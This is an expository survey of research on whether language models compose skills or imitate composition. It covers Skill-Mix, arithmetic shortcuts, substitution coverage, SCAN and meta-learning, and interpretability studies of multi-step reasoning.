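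Meta's LLaMA-2 models allow a rough comparison with the theory, because they come in sizes of 7 billion and 70 billion weights. The theory predicts that a model ten times larger will combine four skills as well as the smaller one combines two. Under the original, more lenient rules, the small model earned full marks on 5 percent of pairs, and the large model earned them on none of the sets of four. The large model did meet the prediction on a less strict measure, the share of skills that a text illustrates, scoring 44 percent on sets of four against the small model's 37 percent on pairs. This isn't a fair test, because the theory is about understanding text rather than writing it. The prediction also assumes that training data grows with the model, but both models had the same data.

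### Estimating how many combinations are new

Good marks don't prove that a combination is new, since the training text might contain a similar passage. Yu and colleagues address this by estimating how often a combination would appear in that text. Let pₛ be the chance that a random passage illustrates a given skill, averaged over all the skills, and pₜ the same chance for a topic. Let L be the number of sentences in the training text, used as the number of passages. If skills and topics occur independently, a particular set of k skills will appear together with a particular topic about pₛᵏ · pₜ · L times.

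With n skills and T topics, there are C(n, k) · T possible tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k skills. The training text therefore covers at most C(n, k) · T · pₛᵏ · pₜ · L of them. A model with a success rate of α can do α · C(n, k) · T of them. In the worst case, every task that the training text covers is among the model's successes. Even then, the share of successes that are new is at least

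1 − (pₛᵏ · pₜ · L) / α

This share is greater than one third if

α > (3/2) · pₛᵏ · pₜ · L

To estimate the frequencies, Yu and colleagues took random three-sentence passages from RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, and had GPT-4 judge whether each illustrated a randomly chosen skill or topic. After removing the common skills, they put pₛ at 0.0144 at most, pₜ at 0.0022 at most, and L at 50 billion at most. These values give the following results.

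| | Five skills | Six skills |
|---|---|---|
| Expected appearances of each task in the text | 0.068 | 0.001 |
| Success rate needed | 0.102 | 0.0015 |
| GPT-4's success rate | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Minimum share of successes that are new | 43% | 99% |

GPT-4 passes narrowly with five skills and easily with six. The narrow pass depends on how much text GPT-4 trained on, which is not public. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) assume two trillion tokens and give a threshold of 11 percent for five skills. That figure is 0.068 scaled up to the larger corpus, without the factor of 3/2. Beating it shows that some of a model's successes are new combinations, but not that at least a third are. With the factor included, the threshold is 17 percent, and GPT-4's 12 percent falls short. In the talk *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, Arora assumes training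 data of about 10 trillion, presumably tokens. A corpus of that size would contain each five-skill task 0.57 times on average, so the calculation could not show that any of GPT-4's five-skill successes were new. At least 90 percent of its six-skill successes would still be new.

The 12 percent estimate is also noisy. Yu and colleagues drew 100 tasks for each value of k. If they removed the common skills by discarding the tasks that used them from those same 100, only about 39 five-skill tasks would have been left, and GPT-4 would have succeeded on about five of them. Even with all 100 tasks, 12 successes would be compatible with a true rate of 7 percent.

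Another assumption is that skills occur independently, but in real text they tend to occur together. A passage about a politician dodging questions is more likely to contain both a red herring and a loaded question than a passage about knots. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills, because checking larger sets takes too much computation. But skills can be independent in pairs without being independent as a larger set. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, any two of these events are independent: the first coin is heads, the second is heads, and the coins match. Yet whenever two of them occur, so does the third.

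With five skills, the argument fails if full combinations are just 18 percent more common than independence predicts, but with six, they would have to be more than 50 times as common. The calculation also counts a combination again each time it recurs. If real passages keep repeating the same few combinations, the training text covers fewer different tasks than the formula allows, which would strengthen the argument.

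Passage length also matters, because the frequencies come from three-sentence passages but a text with six skills may have five sentences. If longer passages contain proportionally more skills, each six-skill task would appear about 0.02 times in RedPajama. GPT-4 would still pass, but it would fail if its training text were also as large as 10 trillion tokens. So the six-skill result is decent evidence that GPT-4 wrote combinations it had not read, while the five-skill result is too borderline to decide either way.

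Yu and colleagues present the calculation as evidence against the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only repeat patterns from their training text. But a combination counts as new here if no single training passage contained all the skills and the topic. With k skills in k − 1 sentences, at least one sentence has to contribute to two skills. A model could handle the remaining skills one at a time, in sentences of a familiar kind.

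### Relying on a model as grader

All these rates depend on the grader. LLaMA-2-70B gave its own texts full marks on 90 percent of pairs, while GPT-4 gave the same model full marks on 28 percent. Yu and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 favoured texts from its own family, and noticed a smaller bias of the same kind among OpenAI's models. That bias could affect the novelty calculation, because GPT-4 graded its own texts.

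Human graders disagreed too much to provide a firm standard. Five researchers in language processing marked five of GPT-4's texts, and their marks for a one-point criterion had an average standard deviation of 0.26. GPT-4's marks differed from the human average by about the same amount. Yu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is a reasonable grader compared with people, which is fair, but five texts is a very small sample. The human graders were also less willing than GPT-4 to agree that a text made sense.

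Small grading errors can have a large effect because full marks require every point. On the strict test with five skills, GPT-4's texts illustrated about four on average, so near misses were common, and a single lenient decision could turn one into a success. Taking the best of three texts gives the grader three chances to make that mistake. However, GPT-4 also estimated how often skills occur in ordinary text. If it was lenient there too, it overestimated pₛ, which made the threshold too high because the formula raises pₛ to the fifth or sixth power.

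### Training small models to combine skills

Zhao and colleagues, another team that included Arora and Goyal, tested whether training on examples could improve compositional skill in small models without making them larger. They divided the 101 skills by type, using the 53 literary and rhetorical skills for training and holding out the other 48, which came from areas such as logic and common sense. GPT-4 then wrote short texts that each used one, two or three skills, and the team kept the 13,957 that earned full marks. The texts with two or three skills used only the training skills, but those with one skill covered all 101 so that the models would learn each held-out skill by itself.

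They trained LLaMA-2-13B on these texts and tested it on combinations of held-out skills. The table gives the percentage of tasks with full marks.

| Training texts | One skill | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 28 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| One skill each | 87 | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Up to two skills | 95 | 75 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Up to three skills | 96 | 78 | 37 | 9 | 2 |

The model trained on single skills is the important control. Its success rate with one skill rose sharply to 87 percent, so if combining skills added no difficulty, it would have succeeded with three skills about 66 percent of the time (0.87³). It succeeded only 5 percent of the time, so knowing the skills wasn't enough to combine them. Training on examples that combined other skills closed part of the gap.

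The control gave a less clear result for Mistral-7B, another small model. Training on single skills alone raised its rate with three held-out skills from 8 to 20 percent, and training with up to three skills raised it to 49 percent. Mistral also did better with larger sets, reaching 26 percent with four skills and 13 percent with five.

GPT-4 had written the training texts and also graded the results, so the models might have learned only to produce text that GPT-4 scores highly. To check this, Zhao and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus grade LLaMA-2-13B on tasks drawn from all 101 skills. On tasks combining three skills, GPT-4 gave the untrained model 2 percent and the fully trained model 33 percent, while Claude gave them 7 percent and 57 percent. Claude's scores were higher, but both sets of scores showed a large improvement from training.

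Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills, because the models improved on combinations and numbers of skills that were absent from the training texts. But the models may have learned how to do well on Skill-Mix. A model can learn to fit several skills into very few sentences from texts that combine two or three skills, but not from texts with only one. That would be a kind of compositional skill, but it might only help with writing short, dense prose. Zhao and colleagues describe the skills as closely related and leave open how far the ability extends.

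The experiment does count against the idea that a model's size fixes its compositional skill. After training, LLaMA-2-13B got full marks on 33 percent of tasks with three skills drawn from the whole list. LLaMA-2-70B, which is five times larger, had done so on 1 percent in Yu and colleagues' comparable test. The kind of training examples mattered more than their number, since 8,000 texts that included about 2,000 with three skills produced better results than about 10,000 texts with only one or two.

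### Later tests

GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Two later studies used Skill-Mix to compare methods of training small models. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out their reasoning for literary skills and for rhetorical skills separately, then asked for a sentence that used one of each. Models trained this way tend to reason about one skill and stop, because in training the reasoning about a skill always came straight after the question. So Yin and colleagues inserted strings of random letters into some training examples, where reasoning about another skill would go. Qwen2.5-7B earned full marks on 35 percent of pairs with no training and only examples in its prompt, 42 percent after ordinary training, and 49 percent after training with the random letters.

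Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, added new tokens to a model's vocabulary without changing its weights. For each of two skills that Llama-3.2-3B handled badly, modus ponens and statistical syllogism, they trained 20 tokens and put them in the prompt in place of the skill's name. They never trained the two sets of tokens together. When a prompt contained both sets, the model often used both skills successfully in one text, as graded by GPT-5. However, many of the training texts had already combined the target skill with one or two others. As in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, practice at combining skills seems to have carried over to new combinations.

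*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) tests larger, more recent models by comparing their accuracy on questions that need one skill with their accuracy on similar questions inside a long task that needs several. Accuracy dropped by 4 to 10 percent in the mixed setting for all eight commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The strongest models lost only a few points, and questions about planning showed the largest drops. The mixed tasks are also longer, so some of the loss may come from length rather than from combining skills. These models already handle tasks far longer than a paragraph, but switching between skills still seems to reduce their accuracy.

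### What the prompt already supplies

A Skill-Mix task resembles a planning goal in one respect, because it lists conditions that the finished text must meet together. A writer may therefore have to search for a scene that can include every skill, as the duellist's boast included both a falling object and uneven ground.

But the prompt names every skill, just as the list task names every insertion and deletion, whereas a planner has to work out which operations it needs. The skills can also appear in any order. The text would earn the same marks if the duellist complained about the ground before comparing himself to a falling object. Order matters in the delivery example, where unloading the package before driving to London would leave it in Paris.

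## How a statistical learner can imitate composition

A text that combines six skills in a new way could still come from partial matches to familiar sentences. Doubts of this kind are much older than language models. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that neural networks were the wrong kind of theory of the mind, and researchers still debate the question in their terms.

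They compared two pictures of thinking, which they called Classical and Connectionist. In both, some inner states represent things in the world. In the Classical picture, these states also have parts and a grammar, as sentences do, and thinking operates on that structure. In the Connectionist picture, thinking happens as simple units pass activation to one another along weighted connections. This design doesn't require the states for "the truck is in Paris" and "the truck is in London" to share a part that represents the truck.

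Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence was systematicity, the fact that people who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". If thoughts have reusable parts, this needs no further explanation, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order. A network could form one thought and be unable to form the other, so if minds were networks of this kind, it would be a coincidence that people can form both. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a symbolic machine can be built out of a network, but they held that the network would then describe only how the brain implements the machine, and that the explanation of thought would still depend on the symbols.

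According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the resulting dilemma is that a network either fails to capture systematicity or succeeds by merely implementing a symbolic system. Both outcomes are a problem for someone who wants networks to replace symbols in the theory of the mind, but only the first is a problem for planning. A network that lacks systematicity may find a route from Paris to London but be unable to find one back. A network that implements a symbolic system can plan whatever that system can plan.

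In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the best-known modern name for the suspicion. Their objection is based on how the models are trained, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's was based on how networks are designed. A model that has absorbed the statistics of an enormous amount of human writing could seem intelligent by recycling it.

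Literal parroting doesn't explain enough of what models produce. Millière and Buckner report that models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited and they also produce text absent from their training data. The estimate of new combinations in Skill-Mix also suggests that models do more than copy. A more sophisticated sceptic accepts all this but argues that models interpolate, which means that they do well on cases sufficiently similar to their training examples and are unreliable on others.

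This reply relies on the phrase "sufficiently similar", and if every new case that a model gets right counts as similar after the fact, no result could refute the sceptic. The sceptic needs a way to predict which new cases a pattern matcher will get right. Arithmetic is a good place to look for one because we know every step of the calculation.

### Getting the ends of a product right

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, represent a problem as a computation graph, with arrows between the steps as in the graphs of list tasks. For 47 × 36, the graph for long multiplication contains these steps:

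- 7 × 6 = 42, so write 2 and carry 4. Then 4 × 6 = 24, and adding the 4 gives 28. The first row is 282.
- 7 × 3 = 21, so write 1 and carry 2. Then 4 × 3 = 12, and adding the 2 gives 14. The second row is 141, which stands for 1,410.
- 282 + 1,410 = 1,692.

Now imagine a system that can't do any of this but has seen a great many products. It can still get half the digits.

| Digit of the answer | What determines it | Can a shortcut supply it? |
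|---|---|---|
| 1 (thousands) | Any number in the forties times any number in the thirties gives between 1,200 and 1,911 | Yes, from the two first digits |
| 6 (hundreds) | All four digits, through the carries | No |
| 9 (tens) | All four digits, through the carries | No |
| 2 (units) | 7 × 6 ends in 2 | Yes, from the two last digits |

The rule for the units digit works for numbers of any length. The rule for the first digit is a good guess but sometimes fails, because a product of two numbers in the thirties can start with 9 (31 × 31 = 961) or with 1 (32 × 32 = 1,024). Neither rule helps with the middle digits. Changing 36 × 47 to 36 × 48 changes the answer from 1,692 to 1,728, and both middle digits are different. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, so a learner using only these shortcuts would have to guess five or six of them.

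Dziri and colleagues predicted which parts of an answer a model could learn in this way by using relative information gain:

( H(Y) − H(Y|X) ) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left once we know part X of the input. The result is 1 if X determines the digit and 0 if X gives no information about it. For the units digit, the last digits of the two input numbers give exactly 1. Based on this measure, models were expected to learn the first and last one or two digits of the answer, and they did. They also learned the answer's rough size and the number of zeros at the end. An answer with the right length and the right first and last digits looks like a real calculation with a small mistake, but the system may not have calculated anything.

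At the time, ChatGPT correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 55 percent of the time and GPT-4 did so 59 percent of the time, and the accuracy of both fell to almost zero as the numbers grew. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out every step produced the same pattern, as did continuing the training for 60 passes through the data, which cost 50,000 dollars.

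To find out what the correct answers had in common, Dziri and colleagues counted how often each value in the model's written working, together with all the steps that led to it, occurred in the training data. These pieces of calculation were much more common when the final answer was right. The researchers conclude that the models matched pieces of the graph to remembered ones instead of applying the rules of multiplication. But part of the difference may come from the method. A false step such as 7 × 6 = 45 can't occur in correctly worked training problems, so wrong answers would tend to contain rarer pieces however the model produced them.

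It is harder to dismiss Dziri and colleagues' finding on products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from this training. Of the model's correct answers, 82.3 percent followed working that contained at least one error, so the written steps did not produce those answers. They suspect that the model had memorised many products during pretraining. That may be a stretch, because there are 810,000 such products. The network could instead have calculated the answers in some way that its written steps didn't reflect.

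They also argue mathematically that long calculations are bound to fail. If each of n independent steps goes wrong with probability ε and errors never cancel out, the chance of a correct result is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1 percent error rate and 100 steps, that is about 37 percent. But the same is true of anyone who makes occasional mistakes, including a person who understands multiplication perfectly, so the argument can't be used to distinguish composition from imitation. It also leaves out the possibility of checking one's work.

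These results are for models from 2023. Millière and Buckner report that leading models have become increasingly good at competition mathematics that requires valid step-by-step proofs, so the scores are of historical interest. The distinction between the first and last digits of a product and its middle digits is still relevant, because it concerns what any learner can pick up from the data.

### How far substitution can reach

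*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines "sufficiently similar" in a way that can be calculated from the training data before a model is tested. Suppose a courier sets prices in two steps. A parcel's size and contents determine its handling class, and the class and the destination determine the price. A learner's training data include sizes, contents, destinations and prices, but not handling classes. In the data, a small parcel of glass costs the same to send as a large parcel of books, whether the destination is London, Calais or Dunkirk. If the data also include the price of sending a small parcel of glass to Paris, the learner can use that match to give the price of sending a large parcel of books there.

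Chang and colleagues call two fragments of input functionally k-equivalent if they have produced the same result in at least k shared contexts and have never produced different results. In the example, k is 3. Starting from the training examples, a learner can reach unseen inputs by repeatedly swapping equivalent fragments. The coverage of the data is the set of all inputs it can reach this way. On this definition, pattern matching is generalization within the coverage.

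To see how well networks do this, they trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on a two-step task. Each input had three positions, with 50 possible tokens in each, and random tables replaced the handling classes and prices. Random tables contain no deeper regularity, so a learner can exploit little except substitution. With 10,000 training examples, a model's accuracy on a new combination depended strongly on how many shared contexts supported that combination. With about 20,000, the models got essentially all the new combinations right.

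The entries available to the training data allowed about 61,000 combinations, so the models had seen roughly a third of them and could supply the rest. A learner that only swaps fragments can therefore appear to compose a great deal. The models would have passed a test that held back combinations at random, as many tests do.

Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, one in 50. The missing answers depended on random table entries that never occurred in training, so even a perfect composer would have done no better.

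Chang and colleagues also prove how much data substitution needs. For n possible tokens, a learner that requires k shared contexts can master the two-step task with about nᶜ examples, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

In the experiments, the data needed grew roughly as the number of tokens raised to the power 2.26. So if the number of tokens doubles, the number of possible combinations grows eightfold, while the data needed grows a little less than fivefold. A three-step task had a higher exponent, 2.58. For each task the exponent was about the same in models with 68 million weights and in models with 1.5 billion, so a larger network did not make up for missing examples.

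Substitution works less well when one part of the input affects the result in two ways. Suppose the courier adds a duty that depends on the parcel's contents. The contents now affect the price both directly and through the handling class. Glass and books may still share a class, but they no longer cost the same to send, so the learner can only swap parcels with the same contents. In the experiment, the 2,500 possible pairs of first and second tokens are spread over 50 intermediate values, so each pair can be swapped with about 50 others. If the second token must stay the same, that average falls to about one.

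As this would suggest, the models fell well short of full accuracy on the task even after training on 50,000 of the 61,000 combinations, and the largest network did not do significantly better. Accuracy reached 96 percent after 36,000 passes through the data, but by then the network seemed to have a separate internal state for every pairing of class and contents, and no single state for the class.

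Written reasoning helped in part. When Chang and colleagues trained models to write the intermediate value before the answer, the exponent for the three-step task dropped from 2.58 to 1.76, because each step became a short task of its own. On the task where one token acts twice, accuracy rose but remained lower than on the simple task under the same conditions.

Chang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that this problem may explain some of the difficulty language models have with planning. In the delivery example, a truck's starting point determines both which port it reaches first and how much fuel it has left when it gets there. If one truck came to Calais from Dunkirk and another came from Paris, perhaps only one has enough fuel to reach London. A learner that treats them alike because they are both in Calais will sometimes strand a package.

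These are all limits on substitution, and a language model may have other ways to generalize. Chang and colleagues describe two. A learner can exploit a general property of an operation, such as addition giving the same result in either order. It can also discover that the same operation applies at several steps. Their random tables exclude both of these by design, but ordinary tasks often allow them. Driving, for example, works the same way on every road, and a learner that has discovered this can use a road it has seen only once.

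### Training networks to compose

In *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether networks can make such discoveries. Their dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and the network must translate each command into actions. For instance, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three steps. Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one word at a time.

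According to the summary in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks were almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample. They did very poorly when the commands required longer sequences of actions than those in training, or when a command used a word that had appeared in training only by itself. For example, a network that had learned "run", "look twice" and "look twice and jump" might still fail on "run twice and jump". Loula and colleagues (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, explain that the network represented a new verb differently from the verbs it had already learned, so it had no basis for treating the new one in the same way. They then tested new arrangements of only familiar words, such as "jump around right", and again concluded that the networks had not learned to compose.

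High scores on SCAN might not have proved much either. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) argue in *Jump to better conclusions* that the test does not necessarily require strong generalization. The random sample, on which the networks did very well, is barely a test. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that even with 98 percent of the commands held back, each test command without an "and" appeared in the training data eight times on average.

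The "dax" and "fep" experiment was Lake and Baroni's second attempt, and this time they changed the training. In ordinary training, "jump" always means the same thing, so a network can store the word's meaning along with the phrases in which it appears. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) describes training in which every round uses a new miniature language. The network receives a few phrases with their meanings, interprets a new phrase, and moves on to a language in which the words mean something else. Meanings stored in one round are useless in the next, so the network instead learns a way of working out meanings from examples and combining them. Lake and Baroni call this method meta-learning for compositionality. The network was a standard transformer with no added machinery for symbols.

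To compare the network with people, Lake and Baroni gave 25 participants 14 examples of a language and asked them to interpret 10 new instructions. The network's perfect score on this test is based only on its best responses. When they sampled its responses at random, 82.4 percent were correct, close to the 80.7 percent for people. On answers longer than any in the examples, the network scored 77.8 percent and people scored 72.5 percent. The method also reduced the error rate to below 1 percent on the SCAN test with the new verb.

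Lake and Baroni deliberately mixed human-like mistakes into the training at about the rate people made them, which makes the closeness of 82.4 to 80.7 less remarkable. The perfect score is better evidence of skill, but critics have found limits to that skill too. According to Millière and Buckner, the critics report that the network fails on trivial variations of structures it has learned, that its answers depend on which label happens to go with which meaning, and that it can't handle more repetitions than its practice languages included. These critics regard it as a very sophisticated pattern matcher.

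Developers don't deliberately train large language models on thousands of miniature languages, but *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that similar compositional behaviour appears in language models when they learn from examples in the prompt. Ordinary text may provide some of the same practice. For example, a board game rulebook defines a new term and then combines it with others, so a model has to learn the term from the rulebook itself to predict the next word well.

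*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to shapes instead of words. In each puzzle, hidden rules determine how an object on a ten-by-ten grid changes. One rule depends on the object's shape, one on its colour, and one on whether a particular other object is present. For example, L-shaped objects might rotate, yellow ones might move right, and those with a neighbour might grow by a row. The model is given six examples in which one rule applies and six in which two apply. It must then produce the result for an object to which all three apply.

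They trained a transformer with only 5.7 million weights on about 83,000 sets of puzzles, each with its own rules, and tested it on combinations of movements left out of training. For comparison, they also ran an easier version in which the examples showed all three rules applied together. The table gives the percentage of answers with every cell correct.

| Model | Examples show all three rules together | Examples show only one or two |
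|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1 | 2.7 |
| o3-mini (low effort) | 64.0 | 0.5 |
| Small network with meta-learning | 99.9 | 78.3 |

The small network averaged 86.7 percent across four splits of the data. Oddly, o3-mini was the best of the general models when it was shown the full combination and the worst when it had to construct it. In more than 30 percent of its errors, it applied only one of the three rules.

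The comparison is uneven because the small network had trained on tens of thousands of these puzzles, while the general models, which have since been superseded, had only a prompt. An 8-billion-weight model that had won a competition on similar puzzles scored 0.7 percent at first, but 78.2 percent after brief further training on the examples in each test item. A low score here therefore seems to reflect a lack of training, not a fixed inability of transformers. The training also has to closely resemble the target task. When Mondorf and colleagues removed the examples that combined two rules, the small network's average fell to 21 percent, so it had mostly been building three-rule combinations out of two-rule ones.

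### What counts as having the ability

A sceptic can accept all these scores and still deny that the network composes. Vegner and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to two meanings of systematicity. Behavioural systematicity is a pattern in what a system does, such as answering structurally related cases correctly. Representational systematicity is a property of its internal states, which must have parts that the system can rearrange. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about representations, but most tests since have measured behaviour.

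Some animals have passed a test that seems to require the concept "same" without comparing one item with another. In the test, an experimenter shows an animal two red shapes, and it must then choose a pair of blue shapes over a pair with one red and one blue. These animals were responding to how mixed the items were.

Tests can also underestimate a model's compositional skill. In a test called COGS, models translate English sentences into logical formulas, and they did badly on new sentence structures. When other researchers removed some irrelevant symbols and accidental patterns from the formulas without changing their meaning, the same models did much better, so the notation had caused part of the earlier failure.

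We need to know what a test demands before we can infer anything about representations from it. Vegner and colleagues use a scale that Hadley proposed in 1994. A system is weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations in which every word appears in a position it has occupied before. It is strongly systematic if it can also handle words in new positions. An intermediate level covers sentences inside sentences. In the delivery example, a planner that is only weakly systematic and has seen London only as a destination may be unable to plan a delivery from London. Many tests require only weak systematicity, and nobody can properly test a large commercial model for strong systematicity without knowing what was in its training data.

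The two sides would therefore accept different proof. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, having the ability means having structured representations, and good behaviour is at best evidence of them. Vegner and colleagues want a test that demands the right level of systematicity, and evidence from internal activations that the model has the relevant parts and uses them. They add that a model that passed such a test without structured representations would overturn Fodor and Pylyshyn's position.

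The psychologist Steven Pinker named the opposing view eliminative connectionism in 1988. *The Systematicity Challenge, Symbols, and Emergence in Connectionist Networks* describes it as the view that a system that behaves intelligently is intelligent, with no need to find symbols inside it. The essay suggests that much of the AI industry implicitly holds this view. Someone who holds it would say that a system that reliably succeeds on new combinations has compositional ability, and would treat each failure as a problem to solve with better data and engineering.

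Millière and Buckner take a position between these views. They argue that a model trained to predict words may be able to do more than that, since a training objective doesn't fully describe what a system has learned to do. They also don't take benchmark scores at face value. In their reading, transformers can learn systematic computations with suitable training, but it remains open whether these amount to a classical symbolic system, and it is harder to say how far the finding extends to models trained on ordinary text. They say the dispute over Lake and Baroni's network depends on whether the network is compared with an ideal symbolic system, which never fails to reverse "John loves Mary", or with real people, who got about a fifth of the instructions wrong.

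### Whether perfect imitation would be enough

The functional view is attractive for planning. A plan's success doesn't depend on how the planner found it, so it seems that an imitator that never failed on new cases would be as useful as a genuine composer. One could even ask what "imitation" would still mean if the imitator handled every goal on every map.

Testing can't show that a planner never fails, because even a modest map has too many goals to test. If we know that the planner represents roads and trucks separately and applies the same driving rule to each, we have a reason to expect success on an untested route. If we know only that it has succeeded so far, our confidence depends on whether the next goal resembles the earlier ones.

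Actual shortcuts tend to fail at this point. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given a starting point and a destination, the model had to produce a series of turns, and it was excellent at predicting the next one. But when Vafa and colleagues forced it to make detours, the share of valid routes dropped sharply. The map implied by its answers contained roads that could not exist. These errors had done no harm on familiar journeys, because the correct turns were also the usual ones.

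A closed tunnel forces a detour, and so does a customer who wants something no customer has wanted before. Composition matters because it could help with new goals like this customer's. A test that draws its cases from the same source as the training data will mostly miss the failures that such detours cause, as a random sample of SCAN commands did.

A defender of the functional view can answer that more data extends coverage to more goals, and that a system, like a human driver, can be useful without being perfect. Chang and colleagues' results give this some support, since their models learned from one third of a set of combinations and completed the other two thirds. The same results suggest that extending coverage this way takes much more data as steps are added, and works badly when one fact matters in several places at once. How much of real planning is like that is an empirical question.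 One way to investigate it is to take a planning problem a model can solve and replace the familiar names with meaningless ones, which preserves the problem's structure but removes many of the cues a shortcut could use.

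## Composition and planning inside the network

Besides testing a model by replacing the names in a problem, researchers can look inside the network for the intermediate results that composition requires. To answer how far the package is from London, for example, a network needs the package's location, unless it has memorised the answer.

Asking the model how it reached an answer isn't a reliable way to tell these apart. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 and, when they asked how, described the method that schools teach: add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But they found two parallel calculations inside the network. One gave a total of about 92, and the other used the final 6 and 9 to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together these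 give 95. A rough total and an exact last digit are enough for a two-digit sum, whereas shortcuts for the first and last digits of a long product leave its middle digits unknown.

### How an intervention tests for composition

A transformer passes its input through a series of layers. At each token it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. The last layer's activations determine the next word. If the network represents Texas while it answers a question, some pattern in the activations should correspond to Texas. Researchers look for that pattern, change it while leaving the other activations unchanged, and let the remaining layers run. If the network uses the pattern as an intermediate result, the output should change in a way they can predict.

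A network can represent something without using it for the task at hand, so finding the pattern isn't enough. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model represented Spanish in both tasks, but only naming an author depended on that representation.

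The output also has to change to the answer that the altered intermediate result implies. Random damage can make a network give a wrong answer, but it is unlikely to produce that particular one.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It could have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a similar sentence in training.

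To find out, they trained a second network to imitate parts of the first using 30 million features. Each feature is active only on some inputs, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. They then mapped which features influenced which others. In this map, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

The map describes the imitation, so the researchers checked it by intervening on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and Claude responded with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Claude respond with something that wasn't a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

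A stored association between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, because the prompt still said Dallas. The network must have used a representation of the state to find the capital, and the same mechanism worked when the state was a different one. But Lindsey and colleagues also found shortcut reasoning alongside the two-step route, so both may contribute to the right answer.

The researchers report that their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for these, the method captures only a small fraction of what the network does. The Dallas result therefore shows that a model can compose internally, but not how often it does. When the method fails to explain a prompt, the model might be using a shortcut or composing in a way the method can't detect.

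### Two-step questions without written reasoning

Another approach is to ask many two-step questions, require an immediate answer, and count how often the model is right. Earlier research found that models often failed such questions even when they knew both of the facts involved. The successes were hard to interpret because the facts were about real people and places, so the combined answer may have appeared in the training data.

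Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They trained models on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", each in 30 different wordings. For 450 sets of facts, the training also included the two-step question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, so the models practised combining facts. For another 243 sets, the models learned only the separate facts and were then tested on the two-step question.

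All four models, including GPT-4o, learned the separate facts and did well on the test questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance.

One possible cause is the order of the layers. A transformer passes information from earlier layers to later ones, so if it looks up Russ's wife in a late layer but stores her birthplace in an early one, it identifies her too late to look up her birthplace. However, if facts were scattered evenly through the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should have been around 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but accuracy didn't improve.

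Llama 3 8B did answer some questions correctly when the two facts appeared in the same training document or together in the prompt. It also had some success when the second fact was real. For example, the researchers taught it that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language or when it was released. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the invented fact more than 99 percent of the time and the real one about 65 percent of the time. If combining them added no difficulty, it would have answered about 65 percent of the two-step questions correctly, but it answered about 20 percent. Nobody had written about these fictional people, so the model can't have memorised the answers. This shows that it did combine the facts, though not reliably.

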